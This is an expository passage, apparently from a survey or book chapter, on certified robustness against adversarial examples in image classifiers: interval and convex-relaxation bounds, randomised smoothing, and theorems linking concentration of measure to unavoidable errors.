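Katz and colleagues' NP-hardness proof needs inputs close to 0 or 1, but a network accepts everything in between. They tried to exclude the other values by requiring the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε for each input. But when ε is small, every input from 0 to 1 meets this requirement. At x = 0.5, for example, the expression is 0. Requiring it to equal ε would leave only 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* and found that the problem is still NP-hard for networks with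 one hidden layer and one output. They also showed that it becomes easy if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of combinations of ReLU states to consider.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify. But it supports the optimisation argument with a reason that Goodfellow and Papernot did not give in 2017. Probably no algorithm can solve the attacker's problem quickly and exactly for every ReLU network, so a defender who wants proofs for large networks has to accept approximate bounds.

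### Interval bounds

The simplest approximate bound comes from interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the network with a range. If a pixel has the value 0.5 and may change by up to 0.1 in either direction, its range is [0.4, 0.6]. The sum of two ranges runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the ends, and a ReLU acts on each end separately. After the last layer, every output that a perturbation can produce lies within the calculated range. If the range for the predicted class's lead over each other class contains only positive numbers, the image has a certificate.

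For a linear classifier, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of outputs an attacker can reach, w·x + b ± ε‖w‖₁, because each pixel enters the sum once and the attacker can choose each one separately. In a deeper network, it ignores the fact that the hidden neurons all depend on the same pixels. A perturbation that pushes one neuron to the end of its range usually can't do the same for all the others.

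Interval arithmetic can overestimate a function's output range. The smallest example is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, which is always 0. Each ReLU has the range [0, 1], and subtracting one range from the other gives [−1, 1], as if the first ReLU could be 1 while the second is 0. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) gives an example of a network that is robust on each of three neighbouring intervals. Interval arithmetic produces the output range [−1, 1] for all three, so it can't confirm any of the labels.

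The error in interval bounds grows with each layer. In a network with no ReLUs and random weights of +1 or −1, the true range of the output can be calculated exactly. The interval bound is about 12.5 times as wide as the true range with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, and about 125 times as wide with two. This happens because interval arithmetic adds up the sizes of a pixel's effects along every path through the network, although most of those effects cancel out.

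### Convex relaxation

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, got tighter bounds by keeping the linear relations between neurons and loosening only the ReLUs. Suppose a ReLU's input a lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. On a graph, the ReLU's output z follows two line segments that meet at a corner. Wong and Kolter replace them with the whole triangle between the segments and the straight line that joins their outer ends:

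z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, and z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

The triangle contains every input-output pair the ReLU can produce between l and u, and some it cannot. For example, if l = −1 and u = 1, the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5 for an input of 0, although the ReLU outputs only 0. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is linear over the whole range, so no triangle is needed.

All the constraints are now linear, so a linear program can find the lowest lead they allow. The real network satisfies these constraints for every perturbation in the ball, so its lead can't be lower than this minimum. If the minimum is positive for each of the other labels, this certifies that no perturbation in the ball changes the prediction.

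Solving a linear program for every image and every wrong label would take too long, so Wong and Kolter use the dual problem, which is also a linear program. Any feasible solution to the dual gives a lower bound on the original program's minimum. They don't need the best solution, and choose one they can compute with a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network. The calculation also needs the lower and upper bounds, l and u, on each neuron's input, which they compute with the same method, one layer at a time.

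For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the relaxation reduces the range from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5]. Both ReLUs now share the input x, but each can still take a different value within its triangle, and at any x those values differ by at most 0.5. Splitting the problem at x = 0, as Reluplex does when necessary, removes the remaining error because each ReLU is linear on either side. Relaxation bounds like these are fast to compute but loose because they avoid such splits.

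### Networks trained to be easy to bound

Even the tighter bound is often useless on networks trained in the usual way. Wong and Kolter trained such networks on four datasets, and on three of the datasets the bound could not rule out an error rate of 100 per cent. They then trained networks to minimise an upper bound on the loss, calculated from the relaxation. Every step of that calculation is differentiable, so ordinary gradient descent works.

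| Data and permitted change | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Proven upper limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.1 | Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits, 0.1 | On the bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Pictures of clothing, 0.1 | Ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Pictures of clothing, 0.1 | On the bound | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity, 0.05 | Ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
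| Human activity, 0.05 | On the bound | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| House numbers, 0.01 | Ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| House numbers, 0.01 | On the bound | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

(For house numbers, the text of the paper gives a slightly higher limit, 42.09 per cent.)

An attack gives a lower bound on the true robust error, and a proof gives an upper bound. For the digit network trained on the bound, PGD shows that the error is at least 4.11 per cent on the test images, and the certificates show that it is at most 5.82 per cent. No future attack within the ball can raise the error above that limit. For the ordinary digit network, the error could be anywhere from 81.68 to 100 per cent.

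Training makes the bounds tighter because it penalises whatever makes them loose, such as large weights whose effects cancel out and ReLUs whose state remains uncertain. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that bounds from interval arithmetic can be very weak on networks in general, but that with a suitable loss and training schedule the network adapts until they are tight. These networks had better verified accuracy than those trained with more sophisticated bounds.

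Training a network on the bound makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. On pictures of clothing, it more than doubled the error on clean images. Part of this loss may come from robustness itself, since adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. But training on a bound also rules out networks that are robust in ways the bound cannot prove. According to Cohen and colleagues, Wong and others acknowledged in a later paper that many of the weights in such networks become exactly zero. By 2021 the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60 per cent, according to Mirman and colleagues, while the best ordinary classifiers got more than 95 per cent of clean images right.

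Training on Wong and Kolter's bound was also slow. The digit network took about five hours, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. The bound requires a separate pass for every input value and for every ReLU whose state is uncertain, which makes it unworkable for large photographs.

### What interval arithmetic can never prove

Mirman and colleagues asked whether better training could ever close the gap, and proved that some robust networks have no counterpart that interval arithmetic can verify. Their simplest dataset consists of points on a line at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels. The classifier must keep its label constant within a distance α of each point. A network with one hidden layer can always do this, but interval arithmetic cannot prove that any such network does, whatever its width, once there are at least 2/α + 5 points. When α is 0.5, nine points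 are enough for the proof to fail.

The reason is again cancellation. To match the alternating labels, the output has to rise and fall repeatedly. Once a ReLU becomes active, it keeps adding the same slope, so each turn needs another neuron to cancel the existing slope. These slopes cancel in the network's output, but the interval bound adds up their sizes, so it gets looser with every turn until it is too wide near one end of the data.

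Mirman and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for networks of any depth and shape, using a dataset of three points. It matters less for image classifiers, because it requires proofs for all balls inside regions that touch one another. In the experiments on digits, the balls had a radius of 0.1 and the closest pair of different digits that Goodfellow measured was 0.76 apart, so balls around those two digits would be far from touching. On the positive side, earlier work had proved that networks suited to interval arithmetic can approximate any continuous function. Mirman and colleagues present their theorems as an explanation for the low certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the theorems don't show how much of the low accuracy comes from interval arithmetic and how much from ordinary difficulties of training.

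### Randomised smoothing

The methods so far follow the ball through the network, layer by layer. Randomised smoothing ignores the inside of the network. It takes any classifier f and builds another classifier g, the smoothed classifier, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the label that f gives most often:

g(x) = the most probable label of f(x + noise).

Each pixel's noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues had proposed this as a provable defence, using inequalities from differential privacy, and trained the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their guarantee was looser than necessary, and Cohen and colleagues found the tightest possible one.

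Suppose f gives the top label, "panda", to the noisy picture with probability p, where p is more than one half. Then g answers "panda" for every perturbation whose L2 norm is smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64. With the same σ, the radius is about 1.16 when p is 0.99 and zero when p is 0.5.

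To prove this, fix a perturbation d and consider all the classifiers that label the noisy panda correctly with probability p. The proof looks for the one that does worst after the picture has moved by d. Moving the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies in the direction of d. The worst classifier puts its errors where the shifted cloud gains most compared with the original one, which is everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to d. This classifier is linear, so its probability of answering "panda" after the shift is easy to calculate:

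Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖d‖₂/σ).

In the example with p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.3 reduces the probability from 0.9 to 0.75 at worst. At a length of 0.64, the probability can fall to one half, where "panda" could lose its majority. Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well as this one, so the guarantee holds for any f, including a network of any size or design. The formula can't be improved without further information about f, because for any longer perturbation there is a classifier with the same p whose prediction changes.

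This avoids the difficulty in the optimisation argument almost entirely. The defender needs only the number p and can estimate it by sampling, without a gradient, a search or any knowledge of where f makes mistakes. The worst case over the ball has an exact formula because the proof replaces f with a linear classifier. But the guarantee applies to g, not f, and g is accurate only if f can recognise heavily distorted pictures. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on images with added noise.

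In 2019 their smoothed classifiers for ImageNet had the following accuracies:

- With σ = 0.25, they classified 67 per cent of clean images correctly, and 49 per cent were correct with a certified radius of at least 0.5.
- With σ = 0.5, the figures were 57 per cent for clean images and 37 per cent for a radius of 1.
- With σ = 1, they were 44 per cent for clean images and 12 per cent for a radius of 3.

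Random guessing among ImageNet's classes is correct 0.1 per cent of the time. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a perturbation of length 1 can turn one pixel value from black to white or change a thousand values by 8 of the 255 brightness steps each. No other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet photographs at the time.

### The cost of sampling

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each image through the network, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a graphics card of the time. From the results they calculated a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. The certificate therefore has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, whereas a bound from convex relaxation has no such uncertainty, apart from rounding errors.

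The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, we can conclude only that p is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Ten times as many samples would raise this only to about 4.35σ. A much larger radius therefore requires more noise, which hides more of the picture.

Predicting a label without certifying it takes less computation. With 100 samples, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the program withheld an answer for 12 per cent of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 samples, it withheld an answer for 1 per cent. An attacker can choose a perturbation just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie. The program that estimates the smoothed classifier's answer would then often give none, even though the classifier itself would still be right in theory.

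### Where smoothing fails

Smoothing can also make an accurate classifier inaccurate. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) describes two discs of radius 1 in the plane, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). All data lie in the discs. The classifier f answers −1 inside the left disc and +1 everywhere else, so it makes no mistakes. With σ = 1, noise added to the centre of the left disc lands outside the disc 61 per cent of the time, and noise added to any other point in the disc lands outside more often still. The smoothed classifier therefore answers +1 throughout the left disc and gets all of it wrong.

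The two discs are 2 apart, so a robust classifier is easy to find, such as one that divides the plane midway between them. The problem is that f's answers in the empty space affect the vote but not f's accuracy. One remedy is to give noisy points more weight where data are likely, but Głuch and Urbanke constructed another task on which this also fails, with an error rate that grows by a factor exponential in the dimension. Their own method divides the space into small cells and labels each cell by a vote among the data points inside it, which limits how many other points one mistake by f can affect.

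Smoothing works best for the L2 norm. Gaussian noise is equally strong in all directions, and Cohen and colleagues proved that the certified region is exactly an L2 ball when only f's vote shares are known. An L-infinity ball of radius ε fits inside only if its corners do. With n pixel values, each corner is at an L2 distance of ε√n from the centre, so an L2 radius of R certifies an L-infinity radius of only R/√n.

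For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55, so covering changes of 8/255 in every pixel takes an L2 radius of 1.74. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so √n is 388 and the L2 radius would have to be 12.2. Cohen and colleagues certified an L2 radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent of these photographs. That corresponds to an L-infinity radius of 0.0013, about a third of one brightness step. Even if f gave the right label to every noisy copy, certifying a radius of 12.2 with 100,000 samples would need a σ of about 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

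Higher resolution doesn't necessarily make this worse. Cohen and colleagues point out that the content of larger images stays visible under more noise. If each side of a picture is four times as long, averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so a σ four times as large leaves the content just as visible. R can then grow in proportion to √n, which keeps the L-infinity radius the same, though still small. Other kinds of noise give certified regions of other shapes, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to use them and a series of negative results about smoothing.

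### What one certificate covers

A certificate covers only one input and the ball of points within a given distance of it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. For new images it is only a statistical estimate, valid if they come from the same distribution as the test images. As Goodfellow and Papernot warned, the estimate doesn't cover an attacker who starts from a different kind of picture.

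A defender can compute a certificate for an input when it arrives, without knowing its correct label. Wong and Kolter use this to detect attacks. Suppose an attacker takes a picture that the network labels correctly and changes it by at most ε. The original picture is then within ε of the altered one. If a certificate proves that the network gives the same label to every picture within ε of the altered one, the network must label the altered picture correctly too. Rejecting every input without a certificate therefore stops all such attacks, though it also rejects some harmless pictures.

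A prediction can be constant around an input and still be wrong, because the network may have misclassified the original picture or the input may not belong to any of the classes. For a linear classifier, the certified radius grows with the size of the score, so it can be largest for inputs that don't look like any picture. Certificates therefore weaken the optimisation argument but don't affect the coverage argument.

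The networks for unmanned aircraft are an exception. Their five inputs have physical meanings and limited ranges, so Katz and colleagues could state properties for whole regions of the input space instead of balls around examples. For 42 of the networks, they proved that the system never reports "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Earlier certification of such systems had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out errors between the cases tested. In another proof attempt, they found an input on which a network disagreed with the table of correct recommendations it was meant to replace.

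### A certified label that is wrong

The certified ball may also be too large. Goodfellow's closest pair of digits from different classes, a 4 and a 9, are 2.83 apart in the L2 norm. If a classifier labels the 4 correctly and has a certificate with a radius of 3 around it, it must also label the 9 as a 4, which is wrong even though the proof is valid. Researchers call such an input an invariance-based adversarial example, because the classifier's answer stays the same although the correct answer has changed. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues presented cases in which humans judge the certified label to be wrong.

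The same problem arises in the L-infinity norm, but at larger radii. The closest pair of different digits in that norm is 0.76 apart, so the picture halfway between them is 0.38 from each. A classifier can't label both digits correctly and certify a radius of 0.4 around each, because the halfway picture would then need two labels. Such conflicts can begin at even smaller radii, because an attacker may turn a digit into a picture of a different digit that isn't in the dataset. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues found that some pictures change class even within the usual limit of 8/255.

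Training for larger certificates can make this worse, because it rewards the model for giving the same label everywhere in the ball, even where the correct label is different. The benchmark score improves anyway. A certificate is therefore useful only up to the radius at which people would start to label the image differently, and that radius varies with the image and the direction of the change.

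### Do small perturbations matter?

Critics of this research, including Justin Gilmer and colleagues in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), object that real attackers are seldom confined to small perturbations. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, rotate it or choose another picture. Wong and Kolter acknowledge this in their conclusion, mentioning manufactured glasses that defeated face recognition and simple rotations and shifts that fooled image classifiers. Shifting a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white along its edges. The L-infinity distance between the original and shifted images can then be up to 1, ten times the radius of their certificates.

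Supporters of the small ball reply that any robust model must at least be robust within it. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a classifier that fails within the ball isn't safe from that attacker either. This holds if the whole ball belongs to one class. It justifies treating failure in the ball as evidence against a defence, but success there is little evidence of robustness to rotations or glasses. A defender who accepts a rise in clean error from 9.36 to 21.73 per cent on pictures of clothing gets protection only from attacks that a real opponent may have no reason to use.

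Whether an attacker has a reason to keep a perturbation faint depends on who else sees the picture. Zhang and colleagues grant that critics could reasonably ask "so what?" about adversarial examples, and that visible stickers or unusual inputs often achieve the same purpose. They argue that this has changed now that people ask AI models to check images and rely on the answers. A visible sticker could alert someone who looks at the picture while a model describes it, but a faint perturbation gives them no sign that the model has recognised something else.

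## Two concentric spheres and the theorems on unavoidable errors

A certificate can exist only where a classifier is robust. In 2018 several groups of researchers proved limits on robustness that hold for every classifier, whatever its design or training. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, derived theirs from an artificial dataset with two classes, a sphere of radius 1 and a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre. Each example is a random point on one of the spheres, and the classifier has to tell which one.

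Most of the experiments use a 500-dimensional space, so each point is a list of 500 numbers, and its length as a vector determines its class. Classifying a point as "inner" whenever its length is below 1.15 produces no errors and leaves every example 0.15 from the decision boundary, so the task has a robust solution.

### No errors in twenty million tests

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million different points. They tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere and found no errors. This gives 95 per cent confidence that the error rate on each sphere is below 3 in 10 million.

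An attack still found errors, using a form of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after every step. Rescaling keeps the point on its sphere, so its correct label can't change and any wrong answer is a real error. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack reached an error at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

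For the spheres, the attack finds errors on the data manifold, the set of inputs that the data distribution can produce. Some researchers had suspected that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, and the defences PixelDefend and Defense-GAN rely on this idea, but it is wrong for the spheres. The attack found no errors with fewer than 100 dimensions, and with exactly 100 it found them at a distance of about 0.7.

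A simpler network shows how a classifier can be almost always right and still have errors close to most points. This network squares its hidden values, and its boundary is the surface

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is the input after a rotation and the coefficients α come from training. It makes no errors if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. If α₁ is 1.2, the network mislabels the inner point that has all its length in the first direction. But a random point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so the sum is close to the average of the coefficients. The network is right about nearly all random points if this average is around 0.8, even if most of the coefficients are wrong.

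With 50 million training points, the network learned 500 correct coefficients. With one million, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. (The paper gives the number of wrong coefficients as 325 in one place and 394 in another, and the estimated error rate as both 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹.) Gilmer and colleagues then started training from a perfect network. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose, and within 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples again. As in the two-layer networks of Vardi and colleagues, a robust solution existed, but training on the ordinary objective moved the network away from it.

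### Why a small set of errors is close to everything

Suppose a classifier gets 1 per cent of the inner sphere wrong. To keep these errors as far as possible from the other points, we would gather them in one place. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that gives the least amount a set of a given size can grow when it expands, shows that the best shape on a sphere is a cap, the part above a certain height. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, a cap with 1 per cent of the surface begins 0.98 above the centre, close to the pole, and most of the globe is far from it.

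In 500 dimensions, the same cap begins just above the equator. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate has a typical size of 1/√500, or 0.045. A random point's height is one of these coordinates, and its distribution is nearly Gaussian. The highest 1 per cent of points are therefore more than 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at heights above 0.104. Since the average height is zero, the average distance to the cap is also about 0.104.

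For an error set with a share μ of an n-dimensional sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse Gaussian function that also appears in randomised smoothing. The paper's Theorem 5.1 states only that the distance is at most of this order. The proof in the appendix includes an extra factor of √2, but the distances that Gilmer and colleagues simulated for real caps match the formula without it.

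In 500 dimensions, a model with an error rate of one in a million can have an average distance to the nearest error of at most 0.213. This is only about twice the limit for a model with an error rate of 1 per cent, which makes ten thousand times as many errors. Doubling the distance again would require an error rate of about 10⁻²¹.

Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with 60 trained networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. At every error rate they could measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to the largest possible. On this dataset, a defence therefore has to make errors rarer, because it can't gain much by moving them elsewhere. Detecting adversarial examples is also hard, because a typical error of any kind lies close to correctly classified points, so nothing distinguishes the errors an attacker has found. The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier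 without errors, such as the rule based on length.

### Concentration of measure

The sphere is an example of concentration of measure. A distribution is concentrated in this sense if every set with at least half of the probability lies within a short distance of nearly all the rest. On the 500-dimensional sphere, at least 99.997 per cent of the points are within 0.2 of any such set.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that concentration alone is enough to make an imperfect classifier vulnerable. Suppose that more than 99 per cent of all inputs lie within a distance b of any set that has half of the probability, and that a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs. The argument takes two steps:

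1. At least half of all inputs are within b of an error. Otherwise the inputs farther than b from every error would make up more than half, and more than 99 per cent of all inputs would lie within b of them. Some of the errors would have to be among that 99 per cent, which is a contradiction.
2. More than 99 per cent of inputs are within b of the half found in the first step, and so within 2b of an error.

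The proof uses nothing about the classifier except its error rate. It doesn't require knowing where the loss is highest, so the difficulty in the optimisation argument doesn't arise.

Many familiar distributions are concentrated, including the uniform distribution on a cube and any list of independent items. In a list of n independent items, an attacker can turn nearly every input into an error by changing only a number of items proportional to √n. This result does not cover photographs, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values and so are not independent.

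### Changed predictions and true errors

The theorems so far count only true errors, where the classifier's prediction at the perturbed point differs from that point's correct label. Other work counts any perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. The two definitions agree when the classifier labels the original image correctly and the perturbation doesn't change the correct label, but they differ near the border between classes. For example, the rule based on length never makes a true error on the two spheres, but moving any point on the inner sphere outward by slightly more than 0.15 changes the rule's prediction.

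*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) discusses another definition, which compares the new prediction with the correct label of the original input. If the classifier gets the original input right, this is the same as checking whether the prediction changed. Under either definition, even a perfect classifier can have adversarial examples, because its prediction has to change somewhere.

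Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, used the variant to prove a limit that covers perfect classifiers. They treat an image with n pixel values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube, and a classifier as a division of the whole cube into regions, one for each label. At most one label can take up more than half of the cube. For any other label, the proof runs as follows:

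1. The rest of the cube, where the classifier gives different answers, has at least half of the volume.
2. Volume in a cube is concentrated, so the points more than ε away from the rest, in the L2 norm, make up at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube. Only these points are safe from a perturbation of length ε.
3. Let U be the highest density of the images in the class, on a scale where images spread evenly over the cube have density 1. The probability that a random image of the class is safe is at most U times the safe volume.

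The classifier therefore either mislabels the image or changes its answer within a distance of ε, with probability at least 1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε). (The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct to π.) If U is 1, at least 99.3 per cent of the images are either mislabelled already or change label under some perturbation of length at most 1. This holds in any number of dimensions, including in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, where the longest diagonal is 55. A similar result covers sparse changes. If U is again 1, altering 150 of the 3,072 values is enough for 99.8 per cent of the images.

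The theorem is much weaker in the L-infinity norm. If an attacker can change every pixel by 8/255, step 2 guarantees only that a set with half of the cube's volume grows to 53 per cent of that volume. Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets do grow this slowly, so a better proof would not strengthen the guarantee much.

The first step assumes that the classifier labels every point, so everything outside one class's region belongs to the other classes, even though nearly all of that volume looks like static. If the classifier could decline to answer there, the other classes might occupy too little of the cube for the second step to apply, though Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker could still push images into the region of refusals. Their theorem is thus a precise version of the coverage argument. The theorems about true errors require labels only for inputs that the data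 distribution can produce. If a classifier sometimes declined to answer, they would apply to its errors and refusals combined.

Alhussein Fawzi, Hamza Fawzi and Omar Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial Vulnerability for Any Classifier*, dropped the assumption that images fill the cube and assumed instead that a smooth generative model turns random Gaussian vectors into images. In any number of dimensions, at least 97.7 per cent of these vectors lie within a distance of 2 of any set that contains half of them. If moving a vector moves its image at most L times as far, then a change of 2L is enough to take almost any image out of a region that covers half of the vectors or less. How much this limits a classifier depends on L, which can be large.

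### How densely real images are packed

Real images are far from evenly spread over the cube, and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is very sensitive to this. Suppose the images of a class fill a slightly smaller cube, in which each of the 3,072 pixel values covers nine tenths of its full range. The smaller cube has only 0.9^3,072 of the volume, so U is more than 10^140, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 10. The lack of a guarantee at smaller ε doesn't mean the data is safe there, because the same theorem, applied inside the smaller cube, again gives changed predictions at a distance of about 1.

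Shafahi and colleagues also used this dependence on U to argue that having more dimensions does not by itself make images easier to attack. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. This multiplies the number of dimensions, but they proved that the best achievable robustness grows in proportion to the size of the picture. Ordinary networks did become easier to fool on the larger digits, which they attribute to training, while adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts. CIFAR-10 photographs have about as many values as digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, yet networks were far easier to fool on the photographs. They suggest that this is because photographs are more varied and so less densely packed, but concede that nobody can know the true density of real images.

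In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried to estimate it. They took photographs of seeds, photographs of food and computer-generated pictures, and shrank each collection to several resolutions. They drew the smallest box around each class's images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary, and expressed its volume as e^(−λn). For the seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96.

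At λ = 0.80, the bound guarantees nothing until the average squared change per pixel value reaches about λ/π, or 0.25, which is enough to turn every picture into the same grey. Real attacks in the same study needed average squared changes of around 10⁻⁴ or less. The boxes may well be too small, because the researchers had only a few hundred original photographs per class and added rotated, cropped and otherwise altered copies. But for the bound to matter, λ would have to be more than a thousand times smaller.

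Attacks became easier at higher resolution, although the theorem does not cover these images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, some with defences, and measured the average squared change per pixel value that fooled the most robust one on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. Between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels, this fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the generated pictures. The total length of the perturbation still rose, for food from about 2.0 to 5.2, but the length of the pictures grew faster. The trained networks therefore fall between the enlarged digits, where the best possible robustness grows as fast as the picture's length, and random networks, where a perturbation of roughly constant length is enough. The researchers leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry, the data or the networks.

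They also proved that when n is large, forcing one particular wrong label should require hardly any more change to the input than forcing any wrong label. The proof assumes a bounded density, which their own measurements contradict. In the experiments, the average squared change needed to force a chosen label was 2.2 to 3.9 times that needed to force any wrong label.

### Measuring concentration directly

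Researchers can also test whether image datasets are concentrated without estimating a density. They look for an error set that contains a given share of the images but has few other images nearby. If such a set exists, concentration doesn't force a classifier with that error rate to be fragile.

Gilmer and colleagues found a small region of handwritten digits that is far from most others. They cut off the last 1 per cent of the digits along the direction in which digits vary most, and the average L2 distance from a digit to the region beyond the cut was 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. No theorem based only on error rates can explain this difference.

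In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues turned the idea into a general method. For L-infinity perturbations, they covered the densest clusters of training images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. They then counted how many test images lay in this set or within ε of it. They proved that this estimate approaches the true concentration of the data as the numbers of images and boxes grow together.

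The table compares their error sets with the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. Each pair of figures gives the share of test images in error, first without an attack and then under attack.

| Images and permitted change | Error set found | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 1.35%, then 8.28% | 1.20%, then 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 14.22%, then 29.21% | 12.70%, then 52.96% |

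On CIFAR-10, concentration can account for at most 29 of the 53 percentage points, and possibly fewer, since a better search might find an error set with fewer neighbours. For the same reason, the small gap for digits doesn't prove that the trained network is close to the limit, though Mahloujifar and colleagues read it that way.

The estimated limit is lower when the ordinary error rate is lower. Another error set contained 5.94 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images, and 18.13 per cent were in the set or within 8/255 of it. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, from 2024, misclassified 6.32 per cent of clean images and 26.29 per cent of attacked images. Better training has therefore closed much of the gap that existed in 2019, as one would expect if concentration was not what limited the earlier networks. However, nobody has shown that a learning algorithm could find a network whose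 errors fall only in such a set.

### When a robust classifier exists

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. Removing a layer of thickness ε from a class's region leaves the points that are safe from perturbations of length ε. In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface. Removing a layer of thickness 0.01 from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves 0.99^3,072, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, of its volume.

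Pal and colleagues prove that, for inputs scaled to a length of at most 1, a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a volume of at most a constant times e^(−nε). They call this property concentration, but it differs from concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such data localised, and their boxes suggest that image classes are localised.

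Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes could share the same small volume. Pal and colleagues prove that one exists if each class is localised on its own small set and each set remains disjoint from the others when those others are expanded by 2ε. The classifier assigns each class's label to every point within ε of that class's set, and its outputs elsewhere can be arbitrary.

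Their example is a sphere where one class lies within 0.1 of a point P and becomes denser towards P, so that every distance from 0 to 0.1 is equally likely. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density at P is infinite, which makes the bound of Shafahi and colleagues vacuous. A flat boundary at a distance of 0.1 from P classifies everything correctly, and a perturbation of 0.01 can move only a tenth of the first class across it and, in high dimensions, almost none of the second.

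The distance between classes also limits robustness, even for classifiers with no ordinary errors. As with the two digits that are 0.76 apart, if two images of different classes are at most 2ε apart, a classifier robust at radius ε would have to give two labels to the picture halfway between them. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) extends earlier work that turns this into a bound using optimal transport, the theory of how best to match one distribution with another. In a task with two equally common classes, if 10 per cent of each class can be matched in such pairs, every classifier that must label the halfway pictures has a robust error of at least 5 per cent.

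For the two concentric spheres, this bound is zero while ε is below 0.15. At 0.15 one can match every inner point with the outer point directly above it, and the bound jumps to 50 per cent.

### What the theorems rule out

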